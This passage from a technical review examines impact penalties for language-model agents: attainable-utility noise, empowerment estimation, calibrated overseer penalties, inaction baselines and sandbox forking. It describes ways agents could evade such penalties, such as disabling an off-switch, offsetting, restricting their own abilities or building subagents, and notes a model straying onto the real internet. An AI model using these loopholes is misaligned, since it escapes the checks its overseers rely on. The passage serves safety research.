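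Averaging over goals doesn't remove this noise, because AUP adds up absolute differences. With eight attempts per branch, two branches that both have a true rate of 50% will differ by about 20 points on average by chance. If all five goals have this rate, a harmless command receives a scaled penalty of about 0.4, compared with 0.5 for irreversibly deleting the log in the two-file folder. With 100 attempts per branch, the false penalty is still 0.11. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 127,000 attempts per tool call, counting both branches and all five goals.

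Easy goals take far fewer attempts to measure. If a fresh agent can almost always restart the program while the configuration file exists, and never can after the file is gone, a few attempts are enough to show the difference. A program could also skip the measurement for commands that only read files. But someone has to think of restarting the program as a goal, and a list of easy goals protects only what those goals involve. In the grid worlds and SafeLife, AUP worked even though nobody had chosen its goals to match the damage.

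Researchers who train agents face a similar cost, since they also want to know how promising an intermediate situation is. Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, reduce it by combining a critic with real attempts. In the simplest case, the estimate for a state is

(κ · V + n · G) / (κ + n)

The estimate for a state is (κV + nG)/(κ + n), where V is the critic's prediction, G is the average result of n attempts that continue from that state, and κ is the number of attempts the prediction counts as. Jiang and colleagues set κ to 1. If the critic predicts 0.9 and two of four attempts succeed, the estimate is (0.9 + 2)/5, or 0.58. The program then runs more attempts from the states where it estimates that they will correct the critic's prediction most.

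Choosing states this way raised the trained agent's accuracy on a legal reasoning benchmark to 56.5%, from 52.7% when the program picked states at random. Jiang and colleagues checked the critic against the average of 16 attempts per state. When the success rate is near 50%, even that average has a standard error of about 12.5 percentage points. Errors of this size are tolerable in training because they average out over many updates, but they don't average out when a penalty has to stop one particular deletion. FOCUS also estimates values for only one task reward, so five auxiliary goals would need five sets of attempts.

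### Empowerment

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens later, and it requires no auxiliary goals. Suppose the agent in the two-file folder chooses at random between doing nothing, deleting the log, deleting the configuration file and wiping the folder. Each action leads to a different state, so the action provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the next state. With only the configuration file left, two states are possible and the empowerment is 1 bit. In an empty folder it is 0.

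Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to estimate this quantity from text. They define effective empowerment as the average, over the states an agent visits, of

I(a; s* | s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action the agent takes, and s* is the state a random number of steps later. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing a improves a prediction of s* when s is already known. The measure is called "effective" because it uses the actions the agent tends to take, while classical empowerment uses the choice of actions that would maximize the mutual information.

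Counting how often each action leads to each state fails with text, because two differently worded descriptions of the same state look like different states. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, works as follows:

1. A language model converts each observation and action in a set of recorded runs into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. A neural network receives the current observation and learns to pick out the observation that really followed later in the run from a group that also contains observations from other runs. This is called contrastive learning.
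3. The same networks learn to do this a second time with the agent's action as an additional input.
4. The program subtracts the score without the action from the score with it. The average difference is the estimate of empowerment.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in two small text games, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could compute the true values. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The estimates also stayed accurate when the same states appeared in varied wording. In the grid game, their typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for direct counting.

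The method is less dependable in realistic environments, where nobody can compute the true values. Song and colleagues instead checked whether agents with higher estimated empowerment earned more reward. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, the two were correlated in three of four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but showed no relationship in the fourth, a shopping site. The method also overestimated one model's empowerment on the Reddit tasks, because 40% of the model's runs left the test site for the real internet, where it reached many varied pages unrelated to its task.

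Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench. In airline tasks, empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and so did reward. In retail tasks, empowerment fell with size. All three models failed nearly every retail task, and the smaller ones invented many invalid tool calls. Each invalid call produced a different error message, which EELMA counted as influence over the future.

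This failure would be serious for an impact measure, because EELMA estimates influence on observations. An agent's choice of which file to read has a large effect on its later observations, even though reading changes nothing outside its context. A successful deletion does change the files but normally prints nothing, so it may have little effect on what the agent observes.

A more basic objection is that empowerment depends on how many outcomes the agent can choose between, not on which ones they are. If an empty file replaces the configuration file, the agent can still delete either file in the folder, both or neither, so its empowerment stays at 2 bits. A penalty on the change in empowerment would be zero, although nobody can start the program with its old settings anymore. AUP would detect the loss through the goal of keeping the configuration file, and RR would detect it because every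 state that contains the original file has become unreachable. Song and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, giving the example that one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

Empowerment is better suited to detecting gains in access, which AUP penalizes and RR ignores. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration site. Average empowerment was 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure also shows the size of the approximation errors. Still, the method detected when the agent gained access, even though nobody had listed logins as important. Song and colleagues suggest using it to monitor agents, where an alarm can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

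### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati keep the form of the AUP penalty and replace the Q-values with scores that language models can give directly. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, chooses among several candidate actions at each step. The agent gives each candidate a utility score U for how well it serves the task. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, also score each candidate. The penalty for an action a is

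Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a baseline action that the designer considers a safe default. The program carries out the action with the highest value of U − λ · Δ. There is no division by SCALE, because the program adjusts λ as it goes along.

After each action, the program receives a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 that represents the harm done, and updates the weight:

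λ (next step) = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

The designer chooses α, the acceptable rate of harm, and η, the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises the weight λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level only if one step in ten is harmful. If harm is more frequent, λ rises and the agent moves toward the baseline action.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T steps is at most

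α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. If λ̄ were 1, λ₀ were 0 and η were 0.1, the second term would be 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000. The bound holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if an adversary picks them. This answers their objection that AUP offers no principled way to set λ for a safety target.

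The proof requires that the baseline action never cause a loss and that every other action receive a penalty above zero. If all the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, Δ is zero and no weight can prevent the action. The program also has to learn about the harm, so damage that nobody ever reports could not count. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay weakens the bound only slightly, so damage that appears when the program restarts a few days later could still count.

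They also warn that the method controls a long-run rate and is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. A target of 5% would permit an agent to wipe one folder in twenty.

### Results on MACHIAVELLI

The main test with a sequence of connected decisions used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that offer about five actions at each step. Some actions earn more points but involve lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action was for winning. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each action from 0 to 10 on harm prevention, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trustworthiness.

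Overman and Bayati ran two games ten times each for 100 steps, starting from λ = 0. The games have no action for doing nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum, so the agent incurred no loss for violations it could not avoid.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
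|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed within three points of the targets. A target of 15% did not reduce the reward in the first game, while a target of 10% reduced it by about a quarter in the second. In a separate experiment, a coding agent's rate of unsafe code changes stayed within four points of each target, though the agent solved fewer tasks than it did without the penalty.

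These results show that adjusting λ works, but they provide less evidence about the penalty. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations for every available action, and these counts determined both the baseline and the loss. The baseline action's rate of 0.0% therefore follows from its definition. A program with these counts could choose acceptable actions without overseers. An agent with a shell usually has no comparable list of what each command would violate, and impact measures were meant for situations where nobody can write one.

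### Why scores are not attainable values

If Turner and colleagues' hypothesis is right, AUP works with arbitrary goals because damage to the environment lowers the attainable value of many goals at once. Judges' scores can also move together, but for other reasons. For example, five copies of one model may all approve of an action because their shared training leads them to overlook the same problem.

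If the agent deletes the configuration file and a backup exists, it can restore the file, and the true values barely change. If no backup exists, the value of every goal that needs the file falls to zero. Overseers who see only the command and the folder listing receive the same text in both cases, so their scores cannot depend on whether a backup exists, although AUP's penalty depends mainly on that.

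Turner and colleagues also prove a limit on the penalty for reversible changes. Suppose the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, with certainty. For any goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step, the best achievable values in the two states then differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and k = 1, the limit is 1, while the highest possible value is 10. This matches the earlier example, where deleting a log that the agent could restore in one step lowered the value of keeping it from 10 to 9. The proof relies on the agent's ability to go back and then continue as before. Nothing similar limits an overseer's score, so an overseer who dislikes the word "delete" could give this harmless deletion the lowest possible rating.

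The absolute value in the formula loses its purpose as well. AUP penalizes gains to guard against agents that avoid shutdown, but a higher honesty score doesn't indicate that an agent is avoiding shutdown. If the baseline action scores 6 with each of five overseers and another action scores 8 with each, the second action's penalty is 10. At λ = 0.5, which is within the range the weight reached in the games, the agent would lose 5 points from a utility of at most 10 for choosing the action that every overseer considered better.

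Overman and Bayati computed actual Q-values in one experiment, a grid world of 10 by 12 cells. An agent crosses the grid while animals of eight species appear and disappear with the seasons. Each auxiliary goal is to avoid harming one species, and a program calculated the best achievable value for each goal. At almost the same rate of harm, an agent with an adjustable λ earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for ordinary AUP with a fixed λ. The fixed λ made the agent wait too long in winter, when there were few animals to harm.

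The experiments with language models use the overseers' scores in place of these values. Measuring the values would take many attempts, even in the text games. With five auxiliary goals, five available actions and eight attempts for each combination, the agent would need 200 before every move.

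## What counts as doing nothing

Most of the penalties described so far compare an action with doing nothing. In a grid world, the designer adds a no-op to the list of actions. The designer still has to decide when the imagined inaction begins, and early experiments showed that a poor choice makes agents behave strangely. A language-model agent has no built-in no-op, so someone also has to decide what it is. Overman and Bayati picked a stand-in for the text games they used, which also lacked one.

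### Three baselines

Suppose the agent in the two-file folder deletes the log, a colleague then saves a third file there, and the agent finally lists the folder's contents. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish three baselines with which a program could compare the result:

- The starting state is the folder as the agent found it. The missing log and the colleague's new file both count as changes.
- Inaction since the start gives the folder as it would be now if the agent had never acted. It holds all three files, so only the missing log counts, and it counts again at every later step.
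- Stepwise inaction gives the folder as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Listing the files changed nothing, so nothing counts at this step. The log counted once, when the agent deleted it.

The starting state is the easiest baseline to record, but a penalty measured against it also counts everything that changes by itself. Turner and colleagues give the moving hands of a clock as an example. An agent can lower this penalty by stopping the clock, which researchers call interference. Using inaction since the start as the baseline removes the incentive, because the clock's hands also move in that baseline.

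That baseline introduces another fault, called offsetting, in which the agent completes its task, collects the reward and then undoes the result to get closer to the baseline. Turner and colleagues proposed stepwise inaction to prevent this. It counts each action's impact once, at the same step as its reward, so the agent gains nothing by reversing the action later.

### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

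Krakovna and colleagues built a small test for each fault. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell. Stepping into the dish's cell takes the dish off the belt, but the agent can reach the goal just as fast without doing so.

In the vase test, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so under the inaction baseline the intact vase can count as a deviation and incur a penalty at every remaining step of the 20-step episode. The agent can end these penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

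| Test and deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sushi, RR and attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Vase, RR, discounted | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Vase, RR, undiscounted, all differences | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Vase, RR, undiscounted, losses only | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Vase, attainable utility, all differences | Pass | Fail | Pass |

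With the starting state as the baseline, unreachability passes the sushi test only because the agent can't get back to that state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's behavior.

Stepwise inaction passes every test, but so does undiscounted relative reachability (RR) with a baseline of inaction since the start, if it counts only losses of reachability. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version assigns it no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset.

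### Effects that arrive later

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase, so the agent incurs no penalty for the breakage.

Turner and colleagues met this problem in their off-switch test, where the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, the best policy for that goal can still disable the switch at the second. The value attainable for the goal is therefore almost the same whether the agent disables the switch at once or does nothing, and the penalty for disabling it is only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. This is why the version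 of AUP that compared only single steps failed the test.

The repair is an inaction rollout. Starting from both the actual state and the baseline state, a program predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, and compares the two sequences. Turner and colleagues compare them at one later time step. Krakovna and colleagues combine all later steps into a rollout value:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

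Here sₖ is the state after *k* further no-ops, and V is either the value of sₖ for one goal or the reachability of one state from sₖ.

Suppose the agent schedules a job that will delete the configuration file three steps later. Until then the agent could cancel the job, so with γ = 0.9 the goal of keeping the file is still worth 10, and a comparison without rollouts shows no loss. In the rollout the agent never cancels, and the value is 0 from the third step on. The rollout value is 10 × (1 − 0.9³), or 2.71, so the penalty reflects a loss of 7.29. Getting such predictions in practice is a separate problem.

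Lindner and colleagues object that rollouts cut off any plan that takes more than one action. In their example, an agent may jump but cannot prepare its landing. A coding agent that stops a web server in order to restart it with new settings has the same problem, because the server stays down in the rollout. They suggest predicting what the agent would really do next instead of assuming that it stops.

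### When a no-op means a crash

An agent driving a car on a winding road crashes if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise penalty would then ignore coffee the agent spills in the car, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Using inaction since the start as the baseline doesn't always avoid this problem. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving, so doing nothing from the start would also lead to a crash.

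Rollouts also create the opposite problem. When an agent drives a car along a winding road, each turn of the wheel prevents the crash that would follow from a no-op, so a penalty on all differences from the no-op outcome penalizes the agent for steering at every bend. Krakovna acknowledges this in the discussion under the forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* and calls it a general problem with rollouts that still needs fixing.

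For an agent driving a car, following the road would be a better baseline than letting go of the wheel, but this kind of baseline is hard to define independently of the task. An expert could write a safe default for each application, but Lindner and colleagues consider this slow and not always feasible.

Researchers also disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. Their reasoning works for an agent standing beside a conveyor belt, but it is less convincing for an agent driving a car, because the car crashes only if the agent lets go of the wheel.

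### Closing the door on the way out

Offsetting is sometimes what people want. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once it is outside, the default outcome already includes the open door and the broken vase, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. Inaction since the start gives it a reason, because the outcome is compared with one in which the vase is intact.

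Avoiding this fault can conflict with avoiding the two conveyor-belt faults, because a baseline that makes the agent close the door can also make it put a rescued vase back on the belt. Neither baseline can distinguish these cases. Lindner and colleagues do so by asking whether the change is a consequence of completing the task, like the rescued vase, or only a means to it, like the open door.

One proposed solution is to allow all offsetting and let the task reward prevent the harmful kind. The agent would earn reward for as long as the vase is safe, instead of once for rescuing it. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

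1. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects that occur after the task is complete.
2. Some tasks have no state in which they are complete. Keeping an inbox sorted is one such task for a language-model agent.
3. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing for that period. The agent would then close the door, but it would have no reason to reverse changes made before the period, which other people may have relied on when making decisions. The compromise misses any effect that arrives after the period ends.

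### Future tasks and a default course of action

The future-task method gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks later. Without a baseline, this bonus encourages the agent to interfere. For example, if a person is about to eat some food, the agent can keep more future tasks possible by taking the food away.

Krakovna and colleagues work this out for a world with two states, where the first turns into the second by default and nothing can turn it back. The agent gains by holding the world in the first state unless future tasks that need the second are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks that need the first, which is ten times when γ = 0.9.

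An agent has an interference incentive if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns more bonus than the baseline policy does. The bonus itself then gives the agent a reason to interfere.

The bonus counts only when both the agent and an imagined second agent, which has followed the baseline policy so far, have completed the future task. This removes the agent's incentive to preserve a task that would have become impossible anyway, because doing so earns nothing. In the sushi test, an agent without this baseline took the sushi once per episode, and an agent with it never did. When a neural network estimated the values, the rates were 0.64 and 0.05 per episode.

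Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method removes interference incentives when the environment has no randomness. To show what goes wrong otherwise, they give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If a program simulates the baseline separately from the real events, and the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both versions with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the agent guards the real vase, the probability rises to 0.9, so without discounting the agent has an incentive to interfere.

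The two versions would need to share the same chance events. Then the vase survives in both with probability 0.9, whether or not the agent guards it. A simulator can reuse the same random numbers, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. For example, we can't repeat a customer's decision whether to reply to an email with the customer in the same mood both times.

### Agents that restrict themselves

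*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) examines a different loophole. RR and AUP measure what the agent could do, so an agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own abilities.

In one of his grid worlds, the agent's task is to reach a blue button, and the only auxiliary goal is to reach a red one. The agent starts eight moves from the red button. With a discount factor of 0.9, the red goal is worth 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes within one move of the red button, where the red goal is worth 0.9. Measured against inaction since the start, this increase gives a penalty of 0.47. If the agent first disables its ability to turn, it can walk straight past the red button, and the penalty disappears.

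Such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it has an incentive to prevent its later self from choosing freely. Armstrong concluded that the cause is the maximum over the agent's possible actions, which both RR and AUP use with any baseline. He had first asked whether the stepwise baseline causes the inconsistency by resetting at every step.

A commenter replied that a program outside the agent could compute the penalty as if the agent had all its original abilities. This is easier for a language-model agent because its harness has a fixed list of tools. Some self-restriction is good practice, such as giving up permission to delete records before inspecting a customer database. Such a restriction becomes a loophole when the agent can regain the permission later, or when another program keeps it.

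### Agents that create other agents

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* sets out Armstrong's best-known version of the loophole. An agent under a stepwise penalty builds a second robot in three stages:

1. It programs the robot to stand still for two turns and then do whatever earns the most reward.
2. It switches the robot on. The agent's own best route to the red button is unchanged, so the penalty is zero.
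3. It does nothing from then on. A no-op never has a stepwise penalty, and the robot is free to act.

Krakovna replied that rollouts would catch this, because they include what the robot does while its creator does nothing. The designer can also choose auxiliary goals that count an event regardless of who causes it. The counterargument in the same discussion is that the agent may still build the robot if doing so incurs a lower penalty than any other useful course of action.

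Rollouts close the simplest version of the loophole, but they effectively turn the stepwise baseline into one where the agent has done nothing since the robot was created. A penalty on losses then still works, because the agent must remain able to do what it could do before. A penalty on gains becomes much weaker, because it still prevents the agent and robot from pressing the red button but no longer prevents them from being able to press it.

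Counting the robot's abilities as the agent's own would solve this, but it would require a definition of a subagent. A boulder that the agent sets rolling also has effects after the agent stops, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have chosen to do.

### What a language model could do instead

A language-model agent has at least six candidates for a no-op.

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a robot standing still is an empty output, and Naiff and Goel give the empty string as an example of doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) report in *Designing for Doubt* that a program that always returns an empty response scores 38% on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o. The benchmark's grader accepts any result that matches the expected one, however it came about, so doing nothing apparently produced the right result on those tasks.

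A waiting call keeps the session running while time passes. Asking a question leaves the next step to the user. Refusing also stops the work, but the user may have to find out what to do next. Ending the session closes the program's connections and can trigger cleanup that nobody asked for.

Software may treat several ways of doing nothing alike. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with simulated phone apps, ends a turn when the agent replies to the user, whether the reply is a question or a refusal. The two differ in how people react to them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that a deliberate pause looks the same from outside as a crash unless the agent records its reason for pausing.

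Models also vary in how often they say what is missing when they stop, which matters because a user who knows can supply it at once. Seven models faced personnel and server tasks in which something was missing, such as the user's approval, and had no instructions about pausing. Llama 3.1 8B named the missing condition in 49% of the cases where it stopped, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The last candidate baseline is the world in which the agent was never started. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, make this precise by imagining that the AI's activation signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the world in which the signal is blocked. They concede in a footnote that people would probably then try again to switch the AI on.

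### Halfway through a database migration

An online shop asks an agent to move its orders from an old database table to a new one. After two hours the agent has copied half of them. Its open connection locks the old table, so the shop can't take orders until the agent finishes or the connection closes. A reporting program still needs to read the old table.

The agent can finish within minutes, and the figures below ignore those minutes. It can then keep the old table or permanently remove it. A simple penalty adds up the changes in how long the shop is open and how long the old table exists over the 12 hours from the start of the migration. Finishing now gives the shop 10 open hours. The old table exists for 12 hours if the agent keeps it and for 2 if the agent removes it.

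The table assumes how quickly people react to each kind of inaction.

| Doing nothing means | What follows | Shop open | Old table exists | Penalty: finish, keep table | Penalty: finish, remove table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated waiting calls | It looks like work, so nobody steps in | 0 h | 12 h | 10 | 20 |
| An empty reply | The user notices after 4 hours and cancels | 6 h | 12 h | 4 | 14 |
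| A refusal | The user cancels after 1 hour | 9 h | 12 h | 1 | 11 |
| A question | After 1 hour the user says to finish and remove the table | 9 h | 3 h | 10 | 2 |
| Ending the session | The connection closes and the database discards the copy | 10 h | 12 h | 0 | 10 |
| Never having started | The shop never closes | 12 h | 12 h | 2 | 12 |

The penalty for the same careful finish ranges from 0 to 10, depending on the baseline. When the baseline is asking the user a question, the ranking of the two options reverses, because the baseline then includes the user's decision to remove the table. If the user answered that the table should stay, the penalties would be 1 for keeping it and 11 for removing it. Using a question as the baseline therefore turns the impact measure into an estimate of what the user wants. That estimate is useful, but the program has to predict the user's answer, and if it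 could do that reliably, it would have little need for an impact measure.

Counting only losses makes the candidates agree more closely. Removing the table then has a penalty of 10 under four of them, 1 under the question and 12 under never having started. But the car problem returns. Suppose the agent runs an optional check that keeps the shop closed for another five hours, then finishes and keeps the table. This loses nothing compared with endless waiting, so the penalty is zero under that candidate, but it loses five open hours compared with ending the session.

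Ending the session looks like the best baseline here, because the database was built to discard unfinished work safely. If the agent had saved its changes batch by batch, closing the connection would leave the orders split between two tables. The safe way to stop depends on the tool and on what the agent has already done with it, so somebody would have to specify it for each tool, much like the entries for undoing a call.

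### Clocks, colleagues and scheduled jobs

In a grid world, nothing changes while the agent is choosing its next action. Froger and colleagues point out that most agent benchmarks work the same way. In their benchmark, Gaia2, the clock keeps running while the model generates text, and emails or calendar changes can arrive in the meantime. Time spent deciding whether to act is therefore a period of inaction with consequences. Among the 2025 models they tested, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks.

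This makes the discount factor ambiguous. Suppose the job that deletes the configuration file starts eight hours from now instead of three steps from now. If a step lasts one hour, the rollout loss is 10 × 0.9⁸, or 4.3. If a step is a ten-second tool call, the job is 2,880 steps away and the loss is effectively zero. A designer would have to discount by clock time and decide how far ahead to look, because a job that repeats every week has no last effect at which to stop.

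Inaction since the start also becomes harder to use as a baseline as a session goes on, because other people react to what the agent does. If the agent emailed a supplier in the morning, the afternoon's replies, orders and calendar entries all differ from what they would have been had it sent nothing. Stepwise inaction takes the morning's email as given, which is closer to how a colleague would judge the agent's next move. The office benchmark SABENCH counts only the agent's own writes. This avoids blaming the agent for other people's changes and needs no imagined baseline, but it leaves out what those people do in response to the agent.

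Armstrong's agent builds a robot to escape a penalty, but language-model agents start other agents as part of their work. In one part of Gaia2, the main agent has no direct access to some apps and must message other agents that operate them. Under a stepwise penalty without rollouts, the main agent could ask one of them to clear out a mailbox and then incur no penalty while it waits.

This is easier for the harness than for the grid world. The harness starts each of these agents itself, so it can add their tool calls to the main agent's record without a general definition of a subagent. It can't record actions outside its control. If the agent installs a script on another company's server or asks a person to delete the files, the harness records only the request.

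## Obtaining the outcome of the action not taken

A stepwise penalty compares what happens if the agent acts with what happens if it waits, starting from the same state. Only one of these outcomes can be observed in the real environment. In the grid worlds, a simulator or thousands of practice runs provided the other. For an agent with real tools, a harness can copy the environment and try both options, or a language model can predict the outcome of each.

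### How the grid-world experiments obtained both outcomes

Krakovna and colleagues took every no-op outcome from a perfect model of the environment. They left computing the baseline without such a model to future work. Their inaction rollouts used a function that takes any state and returns the state that follows one no-op. Applying the function repeatedly gives the whole sequence of states, provided that inaction always leads from a given state to the same next state. Their off-switch level did not meet this condition, so they have no stepwise baseline results for that level.

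Turner and colleagues also tested model-free AUP, a version that doesn't use a simulator. It reads the values of both the action and the no-op from its table of learned Q-values. The agent sees the outcome of only one action on each visit to a state, but it returns to the same state many times during practice and tries different actions there. The table records how well each action turned out.

Model-free AUP passed four of the five levels but failed the off-switch test, because comparing single steps gives a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch. When staying on is the only auxiliary goal and the discount factor is 0.996, this penalty is divided by a SCALE of 249, which reduces it to 0.004. At the default weight of 0.67, disabling the switch subtracts 0.003 points, while reaching the goal earns 1.

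The version of AUP that passed all five levels used a perfect simulator to run inaction rollouts up to the ninth time step, and read the learned Q-values at the end of each. In the rollout where the agent left the switch alone, it was shut down and could no longer achieve anything, so the penalty for disabling the switch was large. The simulator was necessary because learned values describe what the agent could do next, not what happens if it keeps doing nothing.

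Neither method transfers directly to the folder. Nobody has a perfect model of a customer's computer, and an agent can't practice on the same folder thousands of times.

### Copying files

Duplicating a whole machine before every command would be slow. Copy-on-write systems avoid most of the work by letting the copies share all unchanged data. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe a file system of this kind called BranchFS, which works as follows:

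1. To create a branch, BranchFS makes an empty directory for that branch's changes. The original folder becomes read-only while branches exist.
2. When a program first changes a file in the branch, BranchFS copies the file into this directory and applies the change to the copy.
3. When a program deletes a file, BranchFS adds a marker that hides it. The original file stays where it was.
4. To read a file, BranchFS looks in the branch's own directory, then in any parent branches, and finally in the original folder. If it meets a deletion marker on the way, it reports the file as missing.
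5. At the end, the harness either commits the branch, which applies its changes to the parent and invalidates the other branches, or aborts it, which discards them.

Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing a change of one megabyte took 2.1 milliseconds, and discarding it took 0.9.

If the agent wipes the two-file folder in a branch, BranchFS only has to add two markers. But when the program that keeps writing to the log adds a single line, BranchFS copies the entire log into the branch. At the write speed Wang and Zheng measured, 631 megabytes per second, copying a five-gigabyte log would take about eight seconds.

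### Copying running programs

A branch of the files doesn't include what programs hold in memory. The program in the folder read its configuration at startup, so it keeps running normally after the configuration file is deleted. A harness also has to copy the running program to measure how the deletion affects it.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves files and running processes together. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top, so it can go back by switching to an older set of layers. It copies only the blocks of a file that change, which avoids the problem with the large log. For processes, it keeps a frozen duplicate that shares memory with the original until one of them writes to it. It restores the earlier state by starting a new process from the duplicate.

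DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save, entirely while the agent was already waiting for the language model, and 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore. Two existing sandboxes based on virtual machines took 0.4 to 1.1 seconds per operation on the same workload. DeltaBox is faster because little changes between steps. In the software tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

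Other systems cover larger environments. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies an entire running container, an isolated environment with its own processes, memory, files and internal network connections. The system needs no administrator rights or changes to the operating system. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports early results for a tool called Chkpt.

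| System | What it copies | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | Files | 0.3 ms to create a branch |
| Chkpt | Files | 66 ms to save |
| Chkpt | 1 GB of memory and files | 1.46 s to save |
| DeltaBox | Files and processes | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to restore |
| TimeTravelContainer | A session of chip-design software | 1.03 s to copy, compared with 86.5 s before |

The measurements come from different machines and workloads, so they indicate only orders of magnitude. Even the longest measured time is short compared with the minutes an agent can spend on a task.

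Databases are harder to copy. Suppose a harness copies a program that has an open connection to a database, but not the database itself. Both copies of the program then work on the same data. If the agent deletes a table in one branch, the table also disappears from the other, so comparing the branches shows no difference. The penalty for the deletion would be zero, even though deleting a table can do serious damage.

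Some databases can create branches of their own data, but Ang and colleagues tested five systems on simulated agent workloads and none completed the benchmark. Neon, one of the five, completed 3% of a 1,000-step search because it limits the number of simultaneous branches. A stepwise penalty is less demanding because it needs only two branches at a time. Speed could still be a problem, since many of the systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch.

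### A stepwise comparison on a fork

Suppose the program, the folder and any backups are all in one sandbox, and the agent proposes to wipe the folder. A harness could compute the penalty in six steps:

1. It waits for any running tool calls to finish, freezes the sandbox, and saves the files and processes.
2. It creates two branches from this snapshot.
3. It runs the command in the first branch and does nothing in the second for the same length of time.
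4. It lets both branches continue without further tool calls and restarts the program in each, so that delayed damage can appear.
5. It tests the auxiliary goals in both branches, for example whether the program starts with its old settings, and adds up the differences.
6. It keeps the branch that matches its decision and discards the other.

The program would fail to start in the first branch and start normally in the second. If the agent proposed to delete only the log, the program would probably start in both. Nobody has to know beforehand that the program reads the configuration file, or whether it needs the log, because running it reveals both. This is the main advantage of a fork over rules and judges, which can use only the information they are given.

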